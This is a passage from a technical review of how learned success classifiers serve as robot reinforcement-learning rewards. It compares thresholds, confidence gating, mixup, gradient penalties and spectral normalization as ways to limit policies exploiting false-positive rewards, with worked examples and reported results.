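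In their theoretical argument, Huang, Liu and colleagues treat the learned reward as an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. An existing bound on the loss from errors in this estimate adds underestimates along the best policy's route to overestimates along the learner's own route. The learner moves towards states with overestimated value, so the overestimates can keep accumulating. This explains why false positives can be worse than false negatives, but a larger upper bound does not prove a larger loss. The researchers also acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partly correct behavior can sometimes help exploration.

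Their remedy gives a reward of 1 the first time the match exceeds a threshold, then moves the agent on to the next instruction. The agent therefore cannot get more reward by staying in a false positive, but a false positive still lets it skip an instruction. A second version subtracts the fraction of time steps on which the previous policy appeared to satisfy the instruction, with a minimum reward of zero. If that fraction were 80%, the reward would drop to 0.2. The table gives scores for the reward model that judges single frames; higher is better.

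| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| One-time reward above threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| The same, less its frequency | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, less its frequency, and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

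In Minigrid, the threshold more than doubled the score, but it made little difference in the other two games. Neither version of the thresholded reward alone did as well as an exploration bonus that ignored the instructions. Combining the frequency-adjusted reward with the bonus gave the best result in *Montezuma's Revenge* and a slight gain over the bonus alone in Minigrid. This is consistent with a strict threshold making rewards rare, since the bonus gives the agent something to pursue between them. Crafter is a poor test of the threshold because Huang, Liu and colleagues found that its fixed list of instructions held the agent back.

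### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Huang, Liu and colleagues set their threshold with conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranks of past scores to make a guarantee about new ones. The calibration set contains only correct matches, which for a success classifier would be success examples left out of training. With 99 such examples and an allowed miss rate α of 10%, the procedure is:

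1. Score all 99 examples and sort the scores.
2. Use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold.
3. Reward a new state if its score is at least that high.

If the new state is a success of the same kind as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten. The detector therefore accepts a new success with probability at least 1 − α, here 90%, no matter how poor the classifier is.

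The guarantee covers recall and does not limit the false-positive rate. If failures score as high as successes, about 90% of failures pass too. The guarantee is also an average over successes, so the detector could reject every success in an unusual pose as long as such poses are rare.

Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new success and the calibration examples are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but successes from a policy that has learned a new way to do the task may not. Applying the same procedure to failures could limit the false-positive rate, but only while new failures resembled those used for calibration.

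### Filtering generated attempts with a threshold

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict threshold where missing a success does little harm. It trains a world model, a network that predicts video from a robot's actions, and lets the robot's policy practise inside it. A vision-language model fine-tuned on real attempts classifies each generated video as a success or failure from 16 of its frames. The policy then learns to imitate the accepted videos and real successes.

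When asked for a plain yes or no, the judge was too generous. Guo, Lee and colleagues labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared the results:

| | Judge's answer: success | Judge's answer: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 68% of the successes and 44% of the failures. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, the initial policy succeeded 22% of the time. If 500 generated videos had that same success rate and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would accept about 75 successes and 173 failures.

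Guo, Lee and colleagues instead count an attempt as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this greatly reduced false positives on the same 40 attempts. The stricter rule can only turn a yes into a no, so it cannot accept more than the original 15 of the 22 real successes. But the world model can generate more videos to replace any successes the rule rejects, while a physical robot would have to repeat the attempts.

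After two rounds, average success on five types of real-robot task rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only real successes. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the threshold, because the ablation experiments varied only the training data.

### Gating progress on confidence

A threshold can also control a reward for partial progress, which is less sparse than a single reward at the end. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits one successful demonstration into five-frame clips and gives each clip a progress value between 0 and 1 based on its position. A network trained on ordinary videos compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration and finds the best match. The robot receives a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough to pass the threshold and the matched clip's progress value is higher than any the robot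 has already reached.

Yang and colleagues set a separate match threshold for each clip by comparing the demonstration with itself, so they need no examples of failure. If a match falls below the threshold, progress stays at its previous value and the reward is zero. The robot is therefore not penalized for entering an unfamiliar state, whereas a large disagreement penalty could make the reward negative.

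In one pair of cloth-folding attempts scored with the confidence gate, the failed attempt earned half as much total reward as the successful one. Without the gate, it earned 1.89 times as much as the successful one. In simulated training on two tasks, removing the gate lowered performance, and so did making it too strict, because it then withheld rewards for real progress.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on a real two-armed robot. The table gives successes out of 30 trials after 90 practice episodes.

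| Task | Before practice | Binary success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the hand-over task, the sparse binary reward did much better than Robometer's more frequent but less reliable one, which is consistent with the view that false positives can do more harm than missing rewards. On clothes folding, the sparse reward gave the policy little to learn from because complete folds almost never happened by chance. RARM did best on all four tasks, but these trials compared entire reward methods, so they don't show how much the gate contributed. Because RARM relies on one demonstration, a robot that finds a different way to do the task may match no clip well enough to earn a reward. Yang and colleagues leave coverage of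 different solutions to future work.

### Predicting eventual success

Other recent methods predict whether an attempt will eventually succeed, instead of judging whether the task is already done. The correct prediction depends on the policy as well as the state. A robot holding a cup above a shelf may have a 30% chance of success early in training and a 90% chance later, so a prediction that was calibrated for the early policy becomes too low even if the robot visits the same states.

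VLAConf bases such a prediction on how familiar each step is. Huang, Gu and colleagues assign a random list of +1s and −1s to each step of successful demonstrations, then train a small network to predict the list from the robot policy's internal features at that step. If the same features occur n times with different lists, the best prediction is the lists' average, whose expected squared length is proportional to 1/n. Long outputs therefore indicate unfamiliar steps. The method combines these values over the attempt so far and converts the result into a probability using Platt scaling, fitted on labelled successes and failures.

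Unlike temperature scaling of an ordinary success classifier, this method can rank an unfamiliar false positive below a familiar success, because the underlying score falls as states become less familiar. It would also give a low score to a real success reached in a new way. Huang, Gu and colleagues tested it for monitoring and for requesting help, not as a reward. On one set of simulated tasks, calling an expert in the 10% of episodes that looked riskiest raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, while calling one in a random 9% of episodes raised it only to 89.7%. They chose the risky episodes after seeing each one in full, so a robot deciding during an attempt might benefit less.

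VLAConf's results on a real robot are weaker. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. VLAConf scored 0.053 on placing a cup, 0.155 on putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 on folding a towel. Always predicting each task's actual success rate, which is known only afterwards, would have given better scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250.

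*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward from the predicted probability of success, p. The model learns from the policy's own successes and failures. It is trained to predict the outcome at the end of an attempt, and at each earlier step to match a slowly updated copy's prediction for the next step. This spreads information about the outcome backwards through the attempt. The reward is p − 1, which is never positive, so the robot cannot gain by prolonging an attempt.

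Wu and colleagues also give failed attempts soft targets between 0 and 1, because some run out of time when the task is nearly done. They use features from a pretrained world model to measure how far each failure is from the nearest group of successes, and closer failures get higher targets. This preserves some reward for near misses but gives up strict calibration, since failures no longer count as zero. It could also raise the score of a false positive that closely resembles a success, such as an attempt that opens the wrong drawer.

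In simulation, this reward raised success rates by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on four sets of tasks. On a real robot, Wu and colleagues compared a reward model updated between two rounds of policy training with one trained once on the same amount of data. With the updated model, the robot picked a carrot from a moving conveyor in 42 of 50 trials, compared with 36 for the other model, and stacked shuttlecocks in 43 of 50, compared with 39. Both differences favor updating the reward as the policy changes, but with 50 trials per method, either could be due to chance.

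## Mixup

Unlike temperature scaling and thresholds, which adjust a trained classifier, mixup changes how the classifier is trained. The classifier learns from weighted averages of pairs of examples, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. This makes scores change gradually between failures and successes, which can help a policy learn before its first success. Mixup does much less to reduce false positives far from the training data.

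### Averaging states and labels

Each training step takes two labelled states, s₁ with label y₁ and s₂ with label y₂, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains the classifier on the blend:

s̃ = λ s₁ + (1 − λ) s₂

ỹ = λ y₁ + (1 − λ) y₂

Suppose s₁ is an image of a success, s₂ is an image of a failure and λ is 0.7. Each pixel of the blend is 70% s₁ and 30% s₂, and the blend's label is 0.7. The cross-entropy loss on this blend is lowest, at 0.61, when the classifier outputs 0.7. A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.39 on the blend, compared with 0.01 on s₁. Blends of two successes have the label 1, and blends of two failures have the label 0.

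The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. With α = 1, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most blends differ only slightly from one of the two original examples. With a large α, λ is usually close to one half.

### A reward that rises before the first success

Singh and colleagues used mixup to shape the reward, and relied on retraining and human labels to deal with exploitation. They argue that a small change in a neural network's input can abruptly change its output, so training on the classifier's score resembles training on a sparse reward.

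In the block example, a steep classifier with the logit 40x − 20 gives a score p of 0.000006 at x = 0.2 and 0.0003 at x = 0.3, so a policy rewarded with p gains almost nothing by pushing the block from 0.2 to 0.3. Mixup trains the score towards x between the labelled failure at x = 0 and the labelled success at x = 1. If the classifier learns this, the same push raises the reward by 0.1.

The benefit is less certain with camera images. The average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, with one faint mug at the start and another on the coaster. A real mug halfway there looks different, so its score rises only if the network generalizes from blends to real intermediate images. Averaging coordinates does give an intermediate position, but in a U-shaped maze that position can be on the wrong side of a wall.

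Singh and colleagues compared mixup with α = 1 to no mixup on their three simulated tasks, where the policy saw 48-by-48-pixel images and the classifier started with ten success examples. Mixup greatly helped door opening and picking up a ball, and slightly hurt pushing a mug. They report this as part of choosing their settings and give no figures. The pattern fits the argument about sparse rewards. Training on the sparse true success signal nearly always failed on the door and failed in most runs on the ball, but it succeeded in some runs on the mug, so a smoother reward had less to add there. The test did not count false positives, so it cannot show whether mixup also reduced exploitation.

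### Scores outside the blends

Every blend lies on a straight segment between two training examples. Mixup therefore sets no target for the score beyond the outermost examples.

In the block example, where the logit is a straight line, ordinary training keeps making the line steeper. With α = 1 and pairs drawn at random, the mixup loss is lowest for a line of about 7.1x − 3.55, because a steeper line would fit the blends badly. This stops the classifier's confidence from growing indefinitely during training, but the logit at x = 3 is still about 17.8, so the false positive there scores above 0.999999. The theorem of Hein and colleagues about growing confidence far from the data also covers ReLU networks trained with mixup, since it depends on the form of the network.

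Mixup can create false positives in the training data. In Singh and colleagues' book task, the success examples showed the book in two different slots. If a classifier took the book's coordinates as input instead of an image, blending one success from each slot would place the book between the slots, and the example would still be labeled 1.

Blends can also lower the score of a real success. Suppose the policy reaches the block's false positive at x = 3, and VICE corrects it by adding that state as a failure and retraining. Mixing the failures at 0 and 3 then produces blends labelled 0 at x = 1, where the real success is. If the three possible pairings are equally common, the average label is about 0.75 just before x = 1 and 0.6 just after it. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem, known as manifold intrusion, and reports that it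 becomes more likely as α grows. It is probably rarer with camera images, because a blend of two photographs seldom matches a real one.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested image classifiers on inputs outside the blends that mixup creates, by moving photographs progressively further in random directions. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then recovered as the images moved further from the training data. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually, along with its accuracy. At one large distance, it still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the ordinary network's accuracy had fallen to chance, 10%. Mixup can thus improve behavior somewhat beyond the region where it supplies labels. However, these directions were random, whereas training a policy favors directions that raise its score.

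### Calibration and unfamiliar images

Most of the evidence that mixup reduces overconfidence comes from classifying photographs into many categories, with no policy involved. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup generally improved calibration on several image datasets and on three text datasets, where they mixed the numerical representations of words. The effect depended on α. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the expected calibration error was 0.023 without mixup, 0.019 with α = 0.4 and 0.100 with α = 1, which made the network underconfident. Singh and colleagues also used α = 1 for their rewards, where underconfidence may matter less because a policy can follow rising scores even if they are all too low.

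Mixup's calibration benefit depends on averaging the labels as well as the images. When Thulasidasan and colleagues averaged the images but gave each blend the full label of the nearer image, the benefit disappeared.

Label smoothing is a simpler way to soften labels, which leaves the inputs unchanged and replaces the labels 1 and 0 with values such as 0.9 and 0.1. In the block example, the best straight line becomes 4.4x − 2.2, which gives those scores at the two labelled points. At x = 3 the score is still 0.99998. Label smoothing limits confidence at the training examples but supplies no labels between them, so it gives less guidance than mixup. In comparisons by Thulasidasan and colleagues, it usually improved calibration over ordinary training, but mixup generally did better.

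Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained much worse results with deeper networks. Averaged over their models, mixup raised the calibration error on four of five image datasets, from 2.4% to 14.2% for bird species and from 2.1% to 18.1% for car models. It helped only on CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 11.6% to 3.7%. They argue that a smooth transition between two classes is not enough for calibration, because mixup does not account for how often each class really occurs in between. A straight-line transition is correct only if the true probabilities also change in a straight line. This is often false for a success classifier, because a book halfway into its slot still counts as a failure.

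Theory suggests that model size also matters. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2021) studies a simple classifier that separates two Gaussian clusters. It proves that mixup can improve calibration when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, but worsens it when there are far more examples than parameters. In the paper's experiments with image networks, mixup likewise helped the larger networks and sometimes hurt the small ones. Mixup is therefore likely to help a success classifier trained on a few dozen images. The paper also proves that mixup helps on data that differ from the training data, but only if the shift is not too large, and a policy that searches for high scores may go well beyond that limit.

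A defense against exploitation also has to separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that mixup can make this harder. A network trained only on blends almost never sees an unmixed example, so it becomes unsure about nearly everything, including familiar images. *RegMixup* adds the ordinary loss on unmixed examples to the mixup loss, which raises the best α to 10 or 20. The network then learns to be confident on real examples and unsure about blends near the midpoint.

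The table combines their results with those of Thulasidasan and colleagues. Each figure is roughly the percentage of cases in which the network assigned lower confidence to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one, so 50 is chance level.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | Other photographs | 80.6 | 83.3 | not tested |
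| STL-10 photographs | Random noise | 73.3 | 95.9 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 96.0 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 88.6 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 86.4 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

Mixup made classifiers much better at recognizing noise, but on unfamiliar photographs it helped slightly in one study and hurt in the other. Images from a robot's camera resemble the photographs more than the noise. RegMixup did best in all three of its comparisons, but nobody appears to have used it for a reward. It might guide a policy less well than plain mixup, because most of its blended labels are close to one half and few of them mark the steps just before success.

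Mixup gives almost no protection against deliberate search. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) reports tests in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an image to mislead the network. Networks trained with standard mixup misclassified more than 99% of these images in all four settings. Like the noise images of Hein and colleagues, these images are a harsher test than a policy's search. The paper's own method, which mixes many examples at once in the network's internal features, made fewer overconfident errors than earlier versions of mixup and was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

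### Mixup in later robot systems

Two later systems added mixup to VICE-style classifiers. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve and slide beads along a rod, without anyone resetting the scene between attempts. Each task had 200 goal images, which took less than an hour to collect, and the reward was the classifier's logit. The published settings list mixup as uniform between 0 and 1, which probably means every λ was equally likely, as with α = 1.

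Mixup may be particularly useful with this reward because the logit is unbounded. A blend labelled 0.7 has a target logit of 0.85, and a network that fits many such blends has less room for extreme values between its training examples. But Zhu and colleagues did not test the system without mixup, so their experiments don't show how much it contributed. They removed two other components, a second policy that moves the objects to new positions and a network that compresses the camera images. On the real hand, the system with the second policy succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while VICE alone failed from most of them. They attribute that difference to the wider range of starting positions.

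*Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaced photographs of the finished task with generated images. For each task, an image-editing model produced 1,024 goal images by altering pictures of the starting scene, for example by removing stains from a table. An ensemble of classifiers learned to distinguish these images from the policy's recent states. The classifiers worked on hidden vectors, the compressed descriptions that a network computes from each image. Mixup averaged these vectors instead of pixels, which avoids double exposures. Whether the average of two vectors corresponds to a real intermediate state depends on how the network arranges them.

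Mixing hidden vectors does not reliably improve calibration. When Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed hidden layers as well as inputs, calibration was generally worse than with ordinary mixup after the same amount of training. On CIFAR-100, one network's calibration error was 0.22 with hidden-layer mixing and 0.047 with ordinary mixup. Training ten times as long with hidden-layer mixing reduced the error to 0.06.

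In simulation, Gao and colleagues compared policies trained on generated goal images with policies trained on real ones. With generated images, the policies cleaned 21.3 of 100 stain patches, switched a light in 75.0% of trials and pushed a cube to its target in 27.9%. With real images, the results were 22.0 patches, 93.3% and 30.0%. These comparisons test image quality, and no experiment removes mixup or the ensemble. On real robots, the learned reward rose almost steadily over the five successful attempts plotted for each task. This suggests that the reward could guide a policy, but plots of only successful attempts cannot reveal false positives.

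More recent robotics papers apply mixup to policies. *TGM-VLA* (2026) reports that task-guided mixup raised a real arm's success rate from 40% to 90% when distracting objects were present, and from 60% to 80% when the background changed. Each task had ten demonstrations and ten trials. *ImMimic* (2025) blends human videos with robot data and changes the mixing weight steadily during training, which worked better than drawing the weight from a Beta distribution. These results concern how a robot acts and don't show whether mixup would make a success classifier give fewer high scores to failures.

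Developers of current reward models instead add realistic failures to the training data. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller RoboReward model without the constructed failures, its average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45 across the whole benchmark, but barely changed on the part that matched the remaining training data. Videos paired with the wrong instruction can teach a model that opening the wrong drawer is a failure. Mixup can't do this by itself, because it only averages the labels already in the data.

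## Gradient penalties and spectral normalization

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization directly limit how fast a classifier's score can rise once the policy leaves the labelled states, whereas mixup and constructed failures only add labels. If the score can change only gradually with the input, a state very close to a known failure cannot get a confident success score. This protection weakens with distance from the known failure, and it depends on how well the distance between inputs reflects the difference between task states.

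### How far a slope limit reaches

The Lipschitz constant of a classifier is the smallest number K for which

|h(s) − h(s′)| ≤ K ‖s − s′‖

holds for every pair of states, where h is the logit and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the inputs. If a known failure has a logit of −3, a state at distance d from it has a logit of at most −3 + Kd. The table converts this bound into a success probability.

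| Distance from the failure | Highest possible score, K = 1 | Highest possible score, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.88 |

With K = 1, a state at distance 2 from a known failure can score at most 0.27, while one at distance 10 can score as high as 0.999. Each known failure gives a separate bound, and the lowest one applies, so the protection is strongest where the training data contain many failures.

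An engineer can lower K only so far, because the classifier must still separate successes from failures. If a failure has a logit of −3 and a success at distance D has a logit of 3, K must be at least 6/D. At that minimum, the bound around the failure reaches 0.5 at a distance of D/2, so the protected zone extends at most halfway to the success.

The bound also limits how quickly the score can fall around a real success. If K is 1 and a real success has a logit of 3, every state within a distance of 2 scores at least 0.73, including any failures. A slope limit can therefore create false positives close to real successes. If the training data contain those failures, training can push their scores below 0.73 only by lowering the success's score too.

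In the block example, the logit is 6x − 3, so K is 6. With K limited to 1, the best straight line is x − 0.5. The false positive at x = 3 drops from above 0.999999 to 0.92, but the labelled success drops from 0.95 to 0.62, so the false positive still ranks first. For a straight line, the limit has the same effect as a temperature of 6. A more flexible network could level off or fall beyond x = 1, but the limit does not require it to. If the network matches the line's scores at the two labelled points, the limit allows any logit from −1.5 to 2.5 at x = 3.

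A slope limit is more useful when the classifier is retrained on the policy's states, as in VICE. Suppose the policy finds a false positive and retraining lowers its logit to −3. Without a limit, the network could lower that one score but leave the scores of neighboring states high, so the policy would only have to move slightly to exploit the classifier again. With K = 1, every state within a distance of 3 from the false positive scores 0.5 or less, including any real successes.

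Distance between camera images is a poor measure of how much they differ for the task. A color image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 8.7 without changing anything about the task. Changing a 10-by-10-pixel patch by 0.3 moves it only 5.2, even though that patch might show whether a peg is in its hole. With K = 1, the brightening alone could raise a failure's score from 0.05 to 0.997.

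### The gradient penalty

A gradient penalty adds a term to the classifier's training loss:

cross-entropy + α (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)², averaged over a set of inputs x

Here D is the network's output, and the gradient ∇D(x) lists how fast D changes with each input value. Its length, ‖∇D(x)‖, is the steepest slope at x. If that slope is at most 1 everywhere, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Reducing the penalty requires computing how the slope depends on the network's weights. This takes a second round of differentiation, which slows each training step.

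Gulrajani and colleagues introduced the gradient penalty in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). In a Wasserstein GAN, the network that scores images, called the critic, returns an unbounded number instead of a probability, and the theory requires its slope to be at most 1. Earlier versions limited the slope by clipping every weight to a small range, which restricted what the critic could learn. The penalty instead pushes slopes toward 1 from both above and below, because in theory the ideal critic has a slope of exactly 1 along lines between suitably paired generated and real examples.

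Two variants do not push slopes below 1 up toward 1. The one-sided form penalizes only slopes above 1, and the zero-centred form penalizes any nonzero slope. The table gives the three penalties for α = 10.

| Slope | Two-sided, α(slope − 1)² | One-sided, α max(0, slope − 1)² | Zero-centred, α slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
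| 6 | 250 | 250 | 360 |

The two-sided form penalizes a flat region as much as a slope of 2. This can help a policy, because a flat reward doesn't show it which way to improve. But the penalty constrains only the size of the slope, so the score could equally rise towards a false positive. The target of 1 is also arbitrary for a success classifier trained with cross-entropy. If the block's position were measured in millimeters instead of meters, the same target would require a slope a thousand times steeper per meter.

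In the block example, the two-sided penalty with α = 10 gives a logit of about 1.01x − 0.50, almost the same as the logit under a strict slope limit of 1. The zero-centred penalty with the same weight gives a nearly flat line, with scores of 0.498 for the failure and 0.502 for the success. Reducing the weight to 0.01 returns these scores to 0.14 and 0.86, but the false positive at x = 3 then scores 0.9999.

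Most comparisons of the three forms come from image generation. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends the one-sided form, which trained more stably and was less sensitive to the weight α. Gulrajani and colleagues found a slight but not statistically significant advantage for the two-sided form across 174 network designs, although their published counts, 100 wins to 77, add up to 177. According to *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (2021), many practitioners still used the two-sided form by default despite the evidence for the one-sided form.

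The zero-centred form also works well for generating images. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) reports that it performed similarly to other penalties, wherever the researchers applied it. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) calls it a successful variant but notes that theory did not yet fully explain why gradient penalties help.

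*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) reports the most relevant tests for a learned reward. The one-sided and two-sided forms of the gradient penalty gave similar results, so an upper limit on the slope was enough in these experiments. The zero-centred form did poorly unless its weight was very small, which fits the block example.

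The effect of a gradient penalty also depends on which output it is applied to. Blondé and colleagues penalize the slope of the probability p, which equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit. In the original block classifier, the logit's slope at x = 3 is 6, but the slope of p there is only about 0.000002 because p is already close to 1. A one-sided penalty on p would therefore have almost no effect on this false positive, whereas a penalty on the logit would penalize the steep slope.

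### Which inputs the penalty reaches

Gulrajani and colleagues apply the penalty at random points on the straight lines between generated and real examples. For a success classifier, these points are blends of the policy's states and success examples, as in mixup. The penalty only restricts how steeply the score changes at these blends, whereas mixup gives each one a label.

An alternative called DRAGAN adds random noise to the real examples and applies the penalty at the resulting points. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) describes it as penalizing the gradient around the real data, while the original penalty smooths the space between the real and generated data.

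Neither method covers the whole input space. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the penalty takes effect only at the sampled points, which leaves large regions unchecked. For example, a block at x = 3 lies outside the interval between the labelled examples at 0 and 1. A straight-line classifier has the same slope everywhere, so a penalty between the examples also limits its slope at x = 3, but a flexible network can obey the limit between the examples and still rise steeply beyond them.

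This matters most for a fixed classifier, because its penalty never covers the states the policy discovers later. If the classifier keeps retraining on the policy's states, those states become endpoints of the lines, and the penalty extends to new regions as the policy reaches them.

### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues proposed for GANs in 2018, limits the slope by rescaling the weights instead of penalizing the slope at sampled inputs. A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and applies a simple function such as the ReLU. W can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most σ, its largest singular value. Dividing W by σ makes this maximum 1. ReLUs never increase distances, so if every layer is normalized this way, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

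Computing σ exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration:

1. When training begins, create a random vector u with one entry for each output of the layer.
2. Compute Wᵀu and divide it by its length to get v.
3. Compute Wv and divide it by its length to get a new u.
4. Take uᵀWv as the estimate of σ.
5. Use W/σ in place of W for this training step, and keep u for the next one.

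Each round multiplies the part of u that lies along a singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. Suppose W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and u starts with equal parts of both. The estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. One round per training step is usually enough because the weights change little between steps. The estimate never exceeds the true value, so the normalized layer may stretch some inputs by a factor slightly above 1 until the estimate converges.

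This upper limit applies to every possible input, including states far from the training data. But the product of the layers' maximum stretches can greatly overestimate the network's slope, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies two features by 1 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a maximum stretch of 1, so the bound for the network is 1, but together they multiply both features by 0.1. ReLUs can reduce the slope further.

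The gap between the bound and the actual slope grows with depth. If each layer after normalization passes on 70% of the slope that the bound allows, five layers have an actual slope of 0.17 and ten layers 0.03. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, the usual method treats the filter's weights as a single matrix. This can underestimate how much the whole layer stretches an image, so the actual slope can exceed the intended bound.

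### Blondé and colleagues' tests on a learned reward

Blondé and colleagues tested these ideas in adversarial imitation learning, with −log(1 − p) as the reward. The agents controlled six simulated bodies, from a double pendulum to a humanoid with 376 state values and 17 action values. Each agent learned from at most ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 steps. The method was off-policy, meaning it reused stored experience from earlier policies. Robots often learn this way because it requires less practice.

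Removing the gradient penalty considerably reduced performance. The researchers tried other simple regularizers, including spectral normalization and label smoothing, but judged that the gradient penalty offered the best trade-off. An on-policy version of the method, which learned only from recent behavior, still reached peak performance without the penalty, although the penalty gave the best result on the humanoid.

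The paper attributes the difference to how each version estimates future reward. An overfitted classifier produces a reward with narrow peaks at the demonstrated states. The on-policy version adds up the rewards from whole attempts, which dilutes a single peak. The off-policy version trains a value network on its own earlier predictions, so a peak in the reward can become a peak in the predicted value, and the policy then overfits to it.

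Two further tests support this explanation over simpler ones. Two methods of rescaling the rewards gave no improvement and sometimes did much worse, which suggests that the changing size of the rewards was not the main problem. All the main experiments also smoothed the value network with a standard technique that adds noise to actions, but this was not enough without the gradient penalty. Smoothing the predicted value was therefore not a substitute for smoothing the reward.

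Blondé and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a reward with a limited slope leads to a value function with a limited slope. The conditions include deterministic behavior by both the environment and the policy. The limit depends on how quickly small differences between states grow over time. Suppose each step multiplies a small difference by m, the reward's slope is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The value's slope is then at most

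1 + 0.99m + (0.99m)² + …

This sum is about 9 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 1. For m = 1.1 it grows without bound, exceeding 56,000 after 100 steps. Even a reward that changes gradually can therefore produce a steep value function if small changes have large consequences, as when a slight shift in grip decides whether an object falls.

Blondé and colleagues then compared applying the penalty on the lines between the policy's states and the demonstrations, around the demonstrations, and around the policy's states. All three methods recovered much of the lost performance in almost every task. Penalizing along the lines generally worked best and gave the steadiest results. The researchers suggest that this creates a smooth path of rising reward from the policy's current behavior to the expert's. As the policy improves, the lines become shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap.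 The other two methods used noise that stayed the same size throughout training, so the penalty often acted on states that the policy would never visit again.

The researchers checked whether the limit held by measuring the classifier's slope along the trained policy's path. Their score equals 1 when the slope is within the limit and falls towards 0 as the slope grows beyond it. The score was near 1 with the penalty on the lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 with either kind of noise, and near 0 without a penalty. In a separate test, they varied the weight of the penalty on the lines from 0.001 to 10. The limit held along the whole path at a weight of 10, but mostly failed at 0.001.

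Blondé and colleagues conclude that a locally Lipschitz reward is necessary for good performance and sufficient for peak performance in their setting. The on-policy result shows that such a reward is not necessary for adversarial imitation in general. The experiments measured how well the agents performed the true task but did not count false positives, so they are good evidence that a slope limit helps off-policy learning and weaker evidence that it prevents exploitation.

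Limiting the slope of a success classifier's score p does not limit the slope of every reward computed from it. The slope of −log(1 − p) is the slope of p divided by 1 − p, so it is twice as steep as p at a score of 0.5 and 100 times as steep at 0.99. Blondé and colleagues argue that this matters little in their setting, because retraining should keep the policy's scores moderate. But a policy that exploits a fixed classifier can reach scores near 1, where the limit on this reward's slope is weakest. If the reward is log p, the problem occurs at scores near 0, which are common early in training.

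Blondé and colleagues also propose a modified reward that encourages the policy to stay where the slope is small. But a small slope does not mean that a state is familiar. The block at x = 3, for example, would pass a test based on the slope of p, because p is almost flat there.

### Two systems on real robots

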